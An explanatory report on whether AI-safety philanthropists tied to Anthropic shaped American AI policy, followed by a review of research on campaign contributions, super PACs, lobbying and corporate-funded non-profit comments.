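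A similar question arises over Ben Buchanan, who came to Biden's White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Matheny founded. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on the export of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Cruz argued that such appointments let AI companies shape policy "from the inside". But the documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so the donor did not pay for his White House work. Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior staff. Many national security hawks also wanted the export limits, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked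 nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* acknowledges, and they had their own reasons.

### Who would profit

The donors have close ties to Anthropic. In 2021 Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and Moskovitz took part. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants, was also one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny had just joined the trust that oversees the company.

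Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea that its funders or grantees act for financial gain "misguided". Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic shares to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He has since worried publicly that Anthropic is advancing too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Coefficient Giving has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to buy mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

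Moskovitz does not stand to get richer from the Anthropic stake, but his foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. The same may soon be true of much of the safety field. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

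This matters most for the organisations that evaluate models. Bass (2026) wrote on X that METR, a group that tests advanced models, is "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funders depend on Anthropic stock. That overstates the link, since a shareholder's foundation is not the company, and he gave no example of METR softening a result. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, has a more direct link. Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. It has downgraded some ratings, so it does not seem merely friendly to the companies. It would still be reasonable to demand the disclosures that an investor in a drug company would have to make when funding a test of its drug.

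Anyone with a stake in Anthropic's success has a reason to want rules that suit the company, but those rules need not be strict. The charge of regulatory capture therefore depends on whether the rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would do so, because only a few companies could cope with it. Levine answered that rules limited to the most advanced models burden the richest developers and spare start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's safety laws also fit Levine's account better than Sacks's complaint about damage to start-ups.

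A narrower version of the charge still stands. A law requiring every large developer to do what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic the least to comply with, giving it an advantage over OpenAI or Meta without affecting start-ups. But some of the donors' aims would hurt the company. Tallinn's priorities for his fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce the value of his own investment in it.

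Sacks thinks the donors brought about too much regulation, but critics on the left think the same network crowded out the rules that would have constrained companies soonest. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives to the tobacco industry, and Raji feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Both sides assume that donors shifted lawmakers' attention, which is easier to believe than either side's claim about the result.

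### Whether the public worried first

Safety donors reply that they are serving existing demand, since most Americans want AI regulated. Sacks thinks the donors manufactured that demand. He points to a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. The two countries also differ in their politics, their press and much else, so the gap does not show what effect the grants had.

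Pew Research Center surveys found that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The figure rose to 52 per cent in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had been making large AI grants since at least 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Because concern rose only long after this funding began, the release of ChatGPT, which millions of people could use, explains the timing better.

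What people worry about also counts against Sacks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, which he described as "not the ones the billionaires talk about." Weiss-Blatt says in an issue of her own newsletter, listed by Reletter's *AI PANIC*, that years of warnings about extinction failed to resonate with the public. If she is right, the donors cannot have manufactured much of the public's distrust by spreading those warnings.

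But this also weakens the donors' reply. Polls show that voters support regulation, not that they asked for reports on catastrophic risk. Mass attention to extinction came only in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread online, as described in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Biden's order and the first state safety laws came earlier. Public unease gave politicians a reason to act on AI, but specialists, many of them with grants from these donors, had more say over which measures they took.

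Events can also persuade politicians whom the donors could not. In May 2026 the Trump administration was close to adopting oversight policies that it had once rejected, as Goldman reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The change followed Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The administration had taken Sacks as its adviser, so it is unlikely to have been captured by the people he attacks. But it turned to policies that people with safety funding had spent years developing.

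### What would settle it

If donors created the agenda, officials without funded advisers should have shown little interest in catastrophic risk. Those officials should have reached similar rules in response to the same events, though perhaps later and in less detail, if donors only helped advance it. Researchers could test this by comparing Senate offices that sought and received a Horizon fellow with those that sought one but did not get one. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would introduce selection bias, because senators who already care about AI are more likely to want a fellow.

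Drafts could also help show influence. The evidence would be strong if a provision appeared in a grantee's memo and nobody else's proposals before it appeared in a law. Cruz's comparison of RAND's six recommendations with Biden's order is weaker evidence because he did not check how many other people had recommended the same things. For journalism, one could compare a Tarbell fellow's articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, and with the outlet's coverage before the fellow arrived.

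The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed one of the movement's biggest donors within days, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Washington's interest in AI risk still grew the next year, so no single donor seems to have been indispensable. But ChatGPT appeared in the same month and Moskovitz kept giving, so the episode cannot show what would have happened without the money.

A fall in the value of AI companies could provide another test. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to such a fall. If their grants shrank and officials kept asking for safety rules, the agenda would look less like the donors' creation. But a crash might also mean that AI progress had slowed, which would give officials a separate reason to lose interest.

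## Do contributions change votes and policy?

Public Citizen and David Sacks blame different donors for the state of AI policy, but both assume that political money changes policy. Many economists and political scientists who have tried to measure the effect doubt that it often does. They argue that donors give to politicians who already agree with them, and that those politicians then vote according to their own beliefs, their party and their voters. If they are right, Leading the Future is spending tens of millions of dollars on people who would have opposed strict AI rules anyway, Public First is doing the same for people who would have supported them, and the law will come out much as it would have without either group's money.

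Ordinary corporate giving looks more like habit than bribery. According to an article on Econlib, an economics website, donations from a firm's employees tend to stay at a fixed share of its revenue and do not rise when a relevant issue comes onto the agenda. A company buying votes would spend most when a vote was near. The sceptics' best-known argument, though, is based on how small the sums are.

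### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while donations could supposedly buy influence over hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending and regulation. Investors normally move money to wherever it earns the most, so if donations reliably bought subsidies and contracts, companies should have kept giving until another dollar spent on politics earned no more than a dollar spent on a factory.

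*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) showed, with figures for particular industries, that the gap was still there a generation later.

| Industry | Political giving, 2000 | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in federal contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies |
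| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports |

Legal limits do not explain the gap. A political action committee could give a candidate $10,000 over a two-year election cycle, but the average gift was $1,700 and only 4 per cent of gifts came near the limit. Two in five of the 500 largest companies had no committee.

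The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 gift from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a member's vote. By his figures, the sugar subsidy would have lost 203–210 in 1985 without the industry's gifts, instead of winning 267–146. At $3,000 each, the 64 additional votes would have cost the industry $192,000, for a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that the return was so high, because other industries would have rushed to copy it and most did not.

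"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most political giving is a form of consumption, like giving to a charity or a public radio station. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 elections, an average of $115 each, and few can have expected a personal return. Even 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05 per cent of their annual pay, close to the share of national income spent on campaigns.

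Tullock's puzzle has other possible answers. Olson's is that each sugar grower would rather let the others pay, so the industry gives less than would serve its interests. Another is that politicians compete for donors and so sell favours cheaply. Ansolabehere and colleagues reply that cheap favours should attract more buyers, but free-riding could keep those buyers away too. The puzzle is a good argument against the idea that American policy in general is for sale, but a weaker one when a narrow provision has a few large beneficiaries. Ansolabehere and colleagues themselves allow that a market might exist "in certain policy niches".

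### Money and votes in Congress

Most research on the question looks at votes in Congress. A researcher records how each member voted on a bill, or on a set of bills, and how much each received from the interested industry, and then estimates an equation of this kind:

vote = a + b × money + c × ideology + d × district + error

Ideology is the member's general outlook, though many researchers use party instead, and district is a measure of what voters at home want. The key number is b, the difference in voting associated with each extra dollar between two members with the same ideology and the same kind of district.

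The equation gives the right answer only if the researcher measures ideology and district well. Party is a crude measure, since two Democrats can differ a good deal over business regulation, and a corporate donor will know which of them is friendlier. If the researcher leaves ideology out, the estimate becomes:

estimated b = true b + c × g

Here g is the extra friendliness to business associated with each extra dollar. Suppose that friendliness runs from 0 to 10, that each point raises a member's pro-business voting by 8 percentage points, and that members who receive an extra $10,000 are half a point friendlier on average. Even if money has no effect, the estimated effect of each extra $10,000 will be 8 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points. A $50,000 difference between two members would then appear to raise pro-business voting by 20 points.

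The equation can also understate the effect of contributions, because donors sometimes concentrate on undecided members, who are less friendly to them than firm supporters. Some gifts also arrive after the vote as thanks, in which case the vote caused the gift.

Researchers have two main ways to separate the effect of contributions from that of a legislator's own convictions. One is to use an instrumental variable, something that changes how much money a member receives but does not directly affect her votes. Common choices are the closeness of her last race and her seniority in the House. These are imperfect, because a member in a close race also has other reasons to vote cautiously. The other is to compare each legislator with herself over time. If she votes the same way whether business gives her a lot or a little that year, her convictions explain her votes better than the contributions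 do.

Ansolabehere and colleagues applied both to the 0-to-100 scores that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. The table shows the results they got without instrumental variables, in points.

| What the comparison holds constant | Extra $10,000 from corporations | Extra $10,000 from unions | Being a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party and the district's voting patterns | +0.32 | −1.14 | +32.6 |
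| Party and the district itself | +0.07 | −0.44 | +40.6 |
| The individual legislator | +0.02 | −0.13 | Not estimated |

The apparent effect of money shrinks as the comparison improves, and in the last row it is too small to distinguish from zero. Even in the first row, $60,000 in corporate gifts moves the score by about 2 points, compared with more than 30 for a change of party.

Comparing legislators with themselves over time can miss the effect of steady contributions. If a company gives a member the same sum every cycle and she stays loyal because of it, neither the contributions nor her votes change, and researchers would mistake her loyalty for conviction. A broad score can also hide a single favour. The Chamber counted 12 to 20 bills in each Congress, so a gift that changed one vote would move a member's score by only 5 to 8 points.

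The same three economists reviewed nearly 40 earlier studies. In about three of every four tests, money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, pooled more than 350 tests from over 30 studies and concluded that contributions affected one-third of the votes studied. The two reviews have similar numbers but differ in emphasis. If money never mattered and researchers had measured everything else correctly, chance would produce a significant result in the expected direction in about one in 40 tests, far less often than the quarter or third found in these reviews.

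Some of the excess could arise because donors give to legislators who already agree with them. Consistent with this, Roscoe and Jenkins found fewer effects in studies that accounted for legislators' ideology. They also found fewer in studies that counted more than one group's money, so a study that measures Leading the Future's spending but not Public First's could find an effect that would disappear if it measured both.

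The effect of contributions also seems to depend on the subject of the vote. In the studies that Ansolabehere and colleagues list, Stratmann's two papers on farm policy found an effect in 21 of 30 tests, while three papers on arms control, the MX missile and aircraft carriers found one in 2 of 22. Voters and parties care more about missiles than about sugar quotas, which leaves donors less room to influence votes on missiles. But researchers may also choose to study sugar because they already suspect influence there. Even two studies that used a good method, comparing legislators with themselves, disagreed. One found an effect in all six of its tests on banking votes, and the other in only 5 of 50 tests on various subjects.

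All these studies are limited because a bill's contents are largely fixed by the time members vote on it. The political scientist Alexander Fouirnaies said in *Research shows how industry spends to influence the legislative agenda* (Mordfin, 2017) that "everything of influence happens well before the vote". For example, if a donor persuades a committee chair never to schedule an AI liability bill, there is no vote to study.

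### Whether donors get richer

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies benefit from their campaign contributions. If politicians reward their donors, a company should be worth more when a candidate it backed wins. Larger and more successful firms tend to back winners, so a simple comparison of companies that backed winners with companies that backed losers would be misleading. The researchers therefore concentrated on very close races, where luck largely decides the result. The companies that backed a narrow winner and those that backed a narrow loser should be similar, apart from whether their candidate took office.

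Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study by three researchers of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010 and nearly 150,000 gifts from corporate committees. A win for a candidate the company had donated to raised its share price by an average of 0.05 per cent, which could easily be chance. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the researchers say they can rule out any gain above 0.3 per cent. They found no larger effect for governors, senators or firms with few other connections.

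The study is strong evidence that one more friendly politician does not greatly increase a company's value, but much weaker evidence that contributions are a poor investment. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races. The study cannot rule out a 0.3 per cent gain in value, which would be $3 million, or 800 times what the company gave.

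Studying only close races also leaves out the most powerful politicians, who rarely face them. The researchers therefore used betting-market odds to study 119 Senate races in which the odds shifted during the campaign. Companies' share prices did not move with the chances of the candidates they had backed.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) had reached a very different answer. It studied close special elections to Congress and found that companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of their share value. An advantage of special elections is that they usually happen on their own, so investors are not reacting to hundreds of other results on the same night. They are also rare, however, so a few unusual races can drive the average. The larger study deserves more weight as a guide to the typical gift, though it does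 not show that Akey's races were flukes.

If donations earn enormous returns, donor companies should lose value when the government restricts giving and gain value when it allows more. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) followed about 450 large companies from 1970 to 2003, through rulings that opened the way for corporate committees and a ban that ended roughly $300 million in unlimited gifts to parties. Donors' share prices did not noticeably react. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda began, by their own account, as "good liberal Democrats" who believed that donors benefit substantially. Their result counts against very high returns, but a ban also binds a company's rivals. If rival donors had been cancelling each other out, all of them could stop giving without losing anything.

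Insurance seems a likely place to find influence because state officials license insurers, approve their prices and award public contracts. Wen's *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking* lists Fouirnaies and Fowler's study of the industry among those that found no large financial gains from donations. But Wen's own 2026 conference paper, on health insurers between 2002 and 2022, found that insurers that gave more in states with a record of corruption received more in public insurance premiums there. Regulators were also less likely to order those insurers to correct problems after an inspection.

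Insurers that donate more might win more contracts only because they are bigger. To address this, Wen used *McDonnell v. United States*, a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that made corruption harder to prosecute. After the ruling, insurers' public premiums in the more corrupt states rose by about $15 million relative to those in other states, and their donations rose too. This is better evidence than a correlation, provided that premiums in the two groups of states would otherwise have moved together. However, an official can award a contract to one company without passing a law, while donors who want a lighter AI statute need many legislators to approve it in public.

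### The states after *Citizens United*

Research on votes also misses the influence money has by changing who holds office, and share prices are a poor guide to what the law contains. The *Citizens United* ruling let researchers study policy directly. In 2010 it forced 23 states to drop bans on independent spending by corporations and, in most cases, by unions too. The other 27 states had no such bans. The ruling works as a natural experiment because the Court, not the state legislatures, chose the timing.

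*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) reports that independent expenditures rose by 127 per cent in the states that lost their bans on corporate election spending and by 48 per cent elsewhere. In the states that lost their bans, the corporate share of corporate and union spending rose from 44 to 68 per cent.

Three teams have asked what happened to policy next, and they disagree most openly about tax.

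| Study | Corporate tax rate in affected states | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens and colleagues | About 4 per cent lower, statistically significant | Lawsuit rules friendlier to business; no clear change on guns, abortion or eminent domain |
| Slattery and colleagues | About 5 per cent lower, not significant | No significant change in tax breaks or revenue |
| Akey and colleagues | Lower, mostly not significant | Labour income up about 4 per cent; fewer state enforcement actions |

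The percentages are shares of the tax rate. Gilens and colleagues found a cut of 0.28 percentage points, on an average rate of about 7 per cent. A company with $100 million of taxable profit in a state would save $280,000 a year. The effect was about twice as large in the eight states that had banned only corporate spending, where unions gained no new freedom to spend against business.

*Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson, 2022) concluded that the ruling had no effect on state taxes. Its best estimate for the corporate rate was a cut of 5 per cent, slightly larger than the 4 per cent that Gilens and colleagues reported, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For most tax rates, the study could rule out only changes greater than 10 to 20 per cent, so its results are compatible with Gilens and colleagues' estimate. The two teams therefore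 disagree mainly about how certain the effect is.

Their methods explain much of the difference. Slattery and colleagues compared the change in tax rates in the affected states with the change in the others. If rates fell by 6 per cent in the first group and by 2 per cent in the second, this method would attribute the difference of 4 percentage points to the ruling. It assumes that without the ruling, rates in both groups would have changed by the same percentage. Gilens and colleagues instead built a comparison for each affected state from a weighted mixture of unaffected states, choosing the weights so that its tax rate followed the real state's before 2010. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the effect.

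Slattery and colleagues object that building the twins involves too much judgement. They also measured percentage changes rather than absolute ones, and followed tax rates to 2020, four years longer than the other team. Even allowing for these differences, the results conflict on one point. Slattery and colleagues found no effect when they looked only at states that had banned corporate but not union spending, where the other team found its largest effect.

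A general swing to the Republicans could also have lowered business taxes, regardless of who was spending. If that swing fully explained the tax cuts, gun and abortion law should have become more conservative too, and Gilens and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. This only partly answers the objection, and neither team has ruled out a small effect or firmly established one.

*The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital* (Akey, Babina and colleagues, 2022) reached a more positive conclusion. It found that incumbents of both parties lost office more often in the affected states and that workers' incomes rose, especially at young firms. The paper's explanation is that well-connected companies already had lobbyists and friends in government, and election spending let newcomers compete with them. This resembles Andreessen and Horowitz's case for small technology firms, but it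 fits the AI super PACs less well, because their money comes from a handful of people who already had access to the White House. The fall in state enforcement of labour and consumer protection law may matter more for AI, because safety laws have little effect unless they are enforced.

*Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy* (Fordham, 2025), published in October 2025 by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports that affected states cut corporate taxes by 4 to 8 per cent. Fordham takes this estimate from Gilens and colleagues, so it should not count as a second finding. Her own contribution is to point out that comparing states can reveal only differences between them. Super PACs became possible everywhere in 2010, and if they pushed policy toward business in all 50 states, all of these studies would miss that effect.

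Slattery and colleagues raise the possibility that the old bans may never have limited corporate influence, because companies could still lobby and their executives could still donate. If so, lifting the bans would change little even if money strongly influenced policy. The three studies also draw on the same ruling and largely the same states, so anything unusual about those states would affect all three results. Together, the studies suggest that freer corporate spending had at most a modest effect within a decade on taxes, an issue on which nearly all companies want the same thing.

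### Donors with a cause

The donors in most of this research are companies that want contracts or lower taxes. Individuals, by contrast, usually give because of what a candidate believes, and many live far from the people they fund. The Monkey Cage's *Members of Congress follow the money, not the voters* (2016) reports that the average House member receives 11 per cent of campaign funds from donors in the district.

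*Out-of-District Donors and Representation in the US House* (Canes-Wrone and Miller, 2021) examines whether out-of-district donations affect how members vote. It compares House votes between 2006 and 2016 with the opinions of all donors to the member's party nationwide, including people who had never given to her but might. Comparing her votes only with the opinions of her own donors would create a selection problem, since they may have chosen her because they already agreed with her.

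Members tended to side with their party's national donors, even after accounting for party, district opinion and the views of primary voters. The link was stronger for members who relied more on money from outside their districts and for those in safe seats. An earlier draft, *Out-of-District Contributors and Representation in the US House* (Canes-Wrone and Miller), explains the result for safe seats by noting that parties expect members to raise money for colleagues and hand out committee posts partly on that basis. A member in a safe seat can risk annoying some voters at home to please the donors who will help her rise. In July 2020 the Democrats expected $275,000 from an ordinary House member and $3.8 million from James Clyburn, the third-ranking Democrat.

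Redistricting makes some members' seats safer for reasons unrelated to how they vote. Canes-Wrone and Miller used this to show that safer seats made members more responsive to donors. They had no equally clean test of whether donors' opinions cause members' votes. Donors and members may both take their views from party leaders or the same television channels, and statistical controls can't completely rule this out. The finding is still a serious problem for the view that only voters and party matter, because it concerns ideological donors who want nothing for themselves. Someone who gives because they fear AI may catastrophically harm people resembles those donors more than a sugar company does.

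Canes-Wrone and Miller studied the average opinion of a very large group across many subjects, whereas the AI networks depend on a few people and one subject. The nearest precedent for that is cryptocurrency. The exchange Coinbase gave the super PAC Fairshake $25 million in a single gift in 2024 (Rowe, 2024, *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*). By May 2026 Fairshake held $165 million. Republicans had just moved a bill the industry wanted through a Senate committee, and they were angry that Fairshake had not yet said which races it would enter, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

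Their anger suggests that some politicians expect help in return for helpful laws, but it does not show that they would have voted differently without the prospect of help. In 2025 a Fairshake affiliate spent $1.67 million on advertisements for Randy Fine and $558,800 for Jimmy Patronis, two Florida Republicans running in special elections. Both were already prominent supporters of the industry, as the Denver Gazette noted, and Republicans had held both seats. Their later votes for cryptocurrency bills could be expected even without the advertisements.

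### From a $1,700 gift to a $25 million one

Marc Andreessen's $25 million to Leading the Future is nearly 15,000 times the average corporate committee's gift in 2000 and 2,500 times the most such a committee could give a candidate. No study of capped gifts includes one close to that size, and the average effect of small gifts cannot be used to estimate the effect of very large ones. If $60,000 moves a voting score by 2 points, $25 million would move it by more than 800 points at the same rate, on a scale that ends at 100.

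A capped gift also differs from super PAC money in that it goes to the candidate, while a super PAC pays for advertisements that help or hurt her. A senator may want to keep a $5,000 donor happy, but she can raise that money from others. It would be harder to make up for the $10 million a group might spend against her, so the threat may influence her even if the group never spends it. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that interest groups had little leverage because politicians could raise enough from individuals in small amounts. That was a fair description of 2000, but in 2024 billionaires and their families supplied nearly a fifth of all federal election spending, by the count that Fordham cites.

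The *Citizens United* studies are a better guide to the AI super PACs than the older research on votes because they deal with unlimited independent spending and measure policy, so they would detect an effect even if no individual legislator changed her mind. But they average over many companies and several elections. They also look at corporate tax, on which business is mostly united, whereas AI companies and their employees are paying for both sides of the argument over AI. If the two sides' money cancels out, spending could rise enormously with little change in the law.

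The older research gives some support to the idea that money matters most on technical provisions, since a deadline for reporting safety incidents is more like a sugar quota than a missile programme. But a pattern in farm votes from the 1980s is not a measurement of AI politics.

Tullock's question also applies to AI, since the industry's political gifts are tiny compared with the value of its companies. Unlike the steady giving that Econlib describes, the AI networks' money arrived as the laws came up, which suggests that some donors expect results. Others may be supporting a cause they believe in, as Ansolabehere and colleagues thought most donors do. This could be true of both an investor who believes regulation will give China the lead and an AI-risk donor who believes a lack of regulation could kill people. For someone worth $5 billion, a $25 million gift is 0.5 per cent of their wealth.

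The selection problem also applies at this scale. A tally of the winners' votes in 2027 will show agreement with donors whether or not the money had any effect, and there are too few large donors for statistics to help much. It is more useful to apply the three-part test to individual bills, starting with what each politician had said before the money appeared.

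## Access, bill drafting and paid expertise

Interest groups spend heavily on work done before a final vote, and studies of votes mostly miss this. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reports that in the mid-2000s interest groups spent over $1 billion a year lobbying Congress, more than their PAC contributions and independent spending on congressional campaigns combined.

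### Who gets the meeting

A group that wants to change a bill first needs the attention of someone who can change it. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get that attention more easily. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 House members, all from one party and none yet sponsoring the bill, to meet about a dozen CREDO members from their districts. Everyone who had agreed to attend had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO told only some of the offices this.

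The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three that were similar in ideology, environmental voting, years in Congress and a few other respects. One office in each group, picked at random, received an email about "local campaign donors", while the other two received the same email but about "local constituents". Because the researchers chose at random which offices were told about the donations, the selection problem does not arise.

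| Who attended | 127 offices, "constituents" | 64 offices, "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but a large difference to who came. The gap in the last row could easily be chance, while the gap for senior staff would arise by chance less than one time in 100. However, these percentages are based on small numbers. Members of Congress attended five meetings with "donors" and three with "constituents", so the finding that they were three times as likely to meet donors depends on eight meetings, and it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

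The experiment cannot show why the offices behaved this way. They may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. The emails did not say that anyone had given to the member in question, and Kalla and Broockman suspect that a large cheque handed over in person would have a stronger effect. The experiment also did not show that access changes policy. Only nine of the 191 members later sponsored the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

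A later experiment with local governments found no advantage for donors. In May 2019, researchers emailed one council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, asking for copies of every email the member had received in the past week. The fictitious sender claimed to be either a frequent political donor or a frequent voter. Self-described donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely than self-described voters to get a reply and 1.3 points less likely to get the emails, differences small enough to be due to chance. Citing the state's freedom of information law, and adding that a lawyer had received a copy of the request, raised the reply rate by 9 points.

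The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The municipal experiment measured whether anyone replied, and the congressional experiment found no clear donor advantage on that measure either. Councils are also legally required to hand over records, and their staff sent most of the replies. Members of Congress can choose whom they meet, so it is reasonable to expect donations to matter more for meetings. Politicians may also see someone who demands their emails as more of a threat than a supporter, even if that person has donated.

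### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who are already on their side. This is odd if lobbying is a way of persuading politicians or of buying their votes, since a rational buyer would go to the undecided. Hall and Deardorff add that congressional offices seek out many think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer.

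They explain lobbying as a subsidy. To have much effect on a law, a legislator has to draft text, find evidence, negotiate and count votes, and her office has too few people to do this on every subject she cares about. A lobbyist does some of the work for her. In economists' terms, this increases her budget, meaning how much she can do, without changing her preferences.

Suppose a senator's staff have 1,000 hours to divide between AI and farming, and she wants them to spend at least 500 on farming. An AI bill she would like to introduce needs 800 hours of work, so she drops it. An AI company then offers draft text, legal analysis and a list of likely supporters, which together save her staff 400 hours. The bill now needs only 400 hours, leaving 600 for farming, so she introduces it. The Senate has a bill it would not otherwise have had, even though the company has not changed her mind about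 anything. The same help would be of no use to a senator who opposed the bill.

This makes the selection problem worse in studies of votes. The senator would have voted for the bill anyway, so even a perfect study of her voting record would correctly find no effect from the company's help. In this case, the company's influence depends on the senator already agreeing with it, so showing that they agreed beforehand does not rule influence out. The same reasoning applies to a company lawyer who drafts a preemption clause for a sympathetic senator and to a fellow, paid by a safety funder, who works for a senator worried about catastrophe.

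The theory fits the pattern of lobbying well, but other theories fit parts of it too. Lobbyists may see their allies most often because allies return their calls. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes trade favours or change minds, though they think the conditions for this are uncommon. The theory also doesn't predict how much policy moves in total, since opponents can subsidise their own allies.

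### Amendments that few people read

Researchers can use written amendments to look for influence before the final vote. In 2009, hundreds of interest groups wrote to the Senate Finance Committee with requests as it worked on the health reform that became known as Obamacare. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, linked those requests to the legislation that followed. She expected contributions to work best where a single legislator could deliver a private benefit to a group without attracting criticism. Groups that gave more got more of what they asked for, and the link was particularly strong for amendments that individual senators offered in committee.

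According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, McKay's later book on the same episode covers 564 amendments and the requests of 866 groups. She used plagiarism-detection software to find where a senator's text followed a lobby group's. Groups willing to raise funds for a senator were more likely to get favours from that senator. Contributions also had more effect on a proposal's chances when legislators had no strong preference of their own.

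Copied wording is better evidence of influence than a match between money and votes, because it shows where an amendment came from. It does not show that the money caused the copying. A senator from a state with many medical-device factories has reason to help their owners even if they don't donate, and her support gives them a reason to fund her. The University of Exeter also notes that most of the amendments never made it into the bill. A senator can please a donor at little political risk by offering an amendment that she expects to fail.

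AI laws contain many provisions of the kind McKay describes, such as the revenue threshold above which a safety law applies. Much of American AI law has come from state legislatures, where companies often ask for amendments of this sort. Researchers could compare the companies' letters with successive drafts of a bill, as McKay did.

### Gifts to non-profits that advise regulators

Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider them before deciding. Officials will expect a company to defend its own interests, and may trust a charity or research group more. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when the company has been giving the charity money. The study matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to the largest American companies.

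A non-profit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company's foundation had given it money in the year before. For example, if its chance of commenting were 5 per cent without a gift, it would be about 9 per cent with one. The comparison accounts for some companies and non-profits being generally close and working on similar subjects. Comments from donors and recipients were also more alike than those from other pairs, and were most alike just after a gift. The agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's wording when a recent recipient had commented.

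Bertrand and colleagues offer two readings. Non-profits may sell their opinions, or a company may look for non-profits that already agree with it on a coming rule and give them the means to say so, much as lobbyists help friendly legislators. The timing counts somewhat against the second reading, since a company would have to spot each new agreement just as it arose. But even an honest comment can mislead an official who does not know that the company paid for the staff who wrote it, because she will think two independent parties agree.

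Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That would be two and a half times what companies gave through PACs and about a third of what they spent on federal lobbying.

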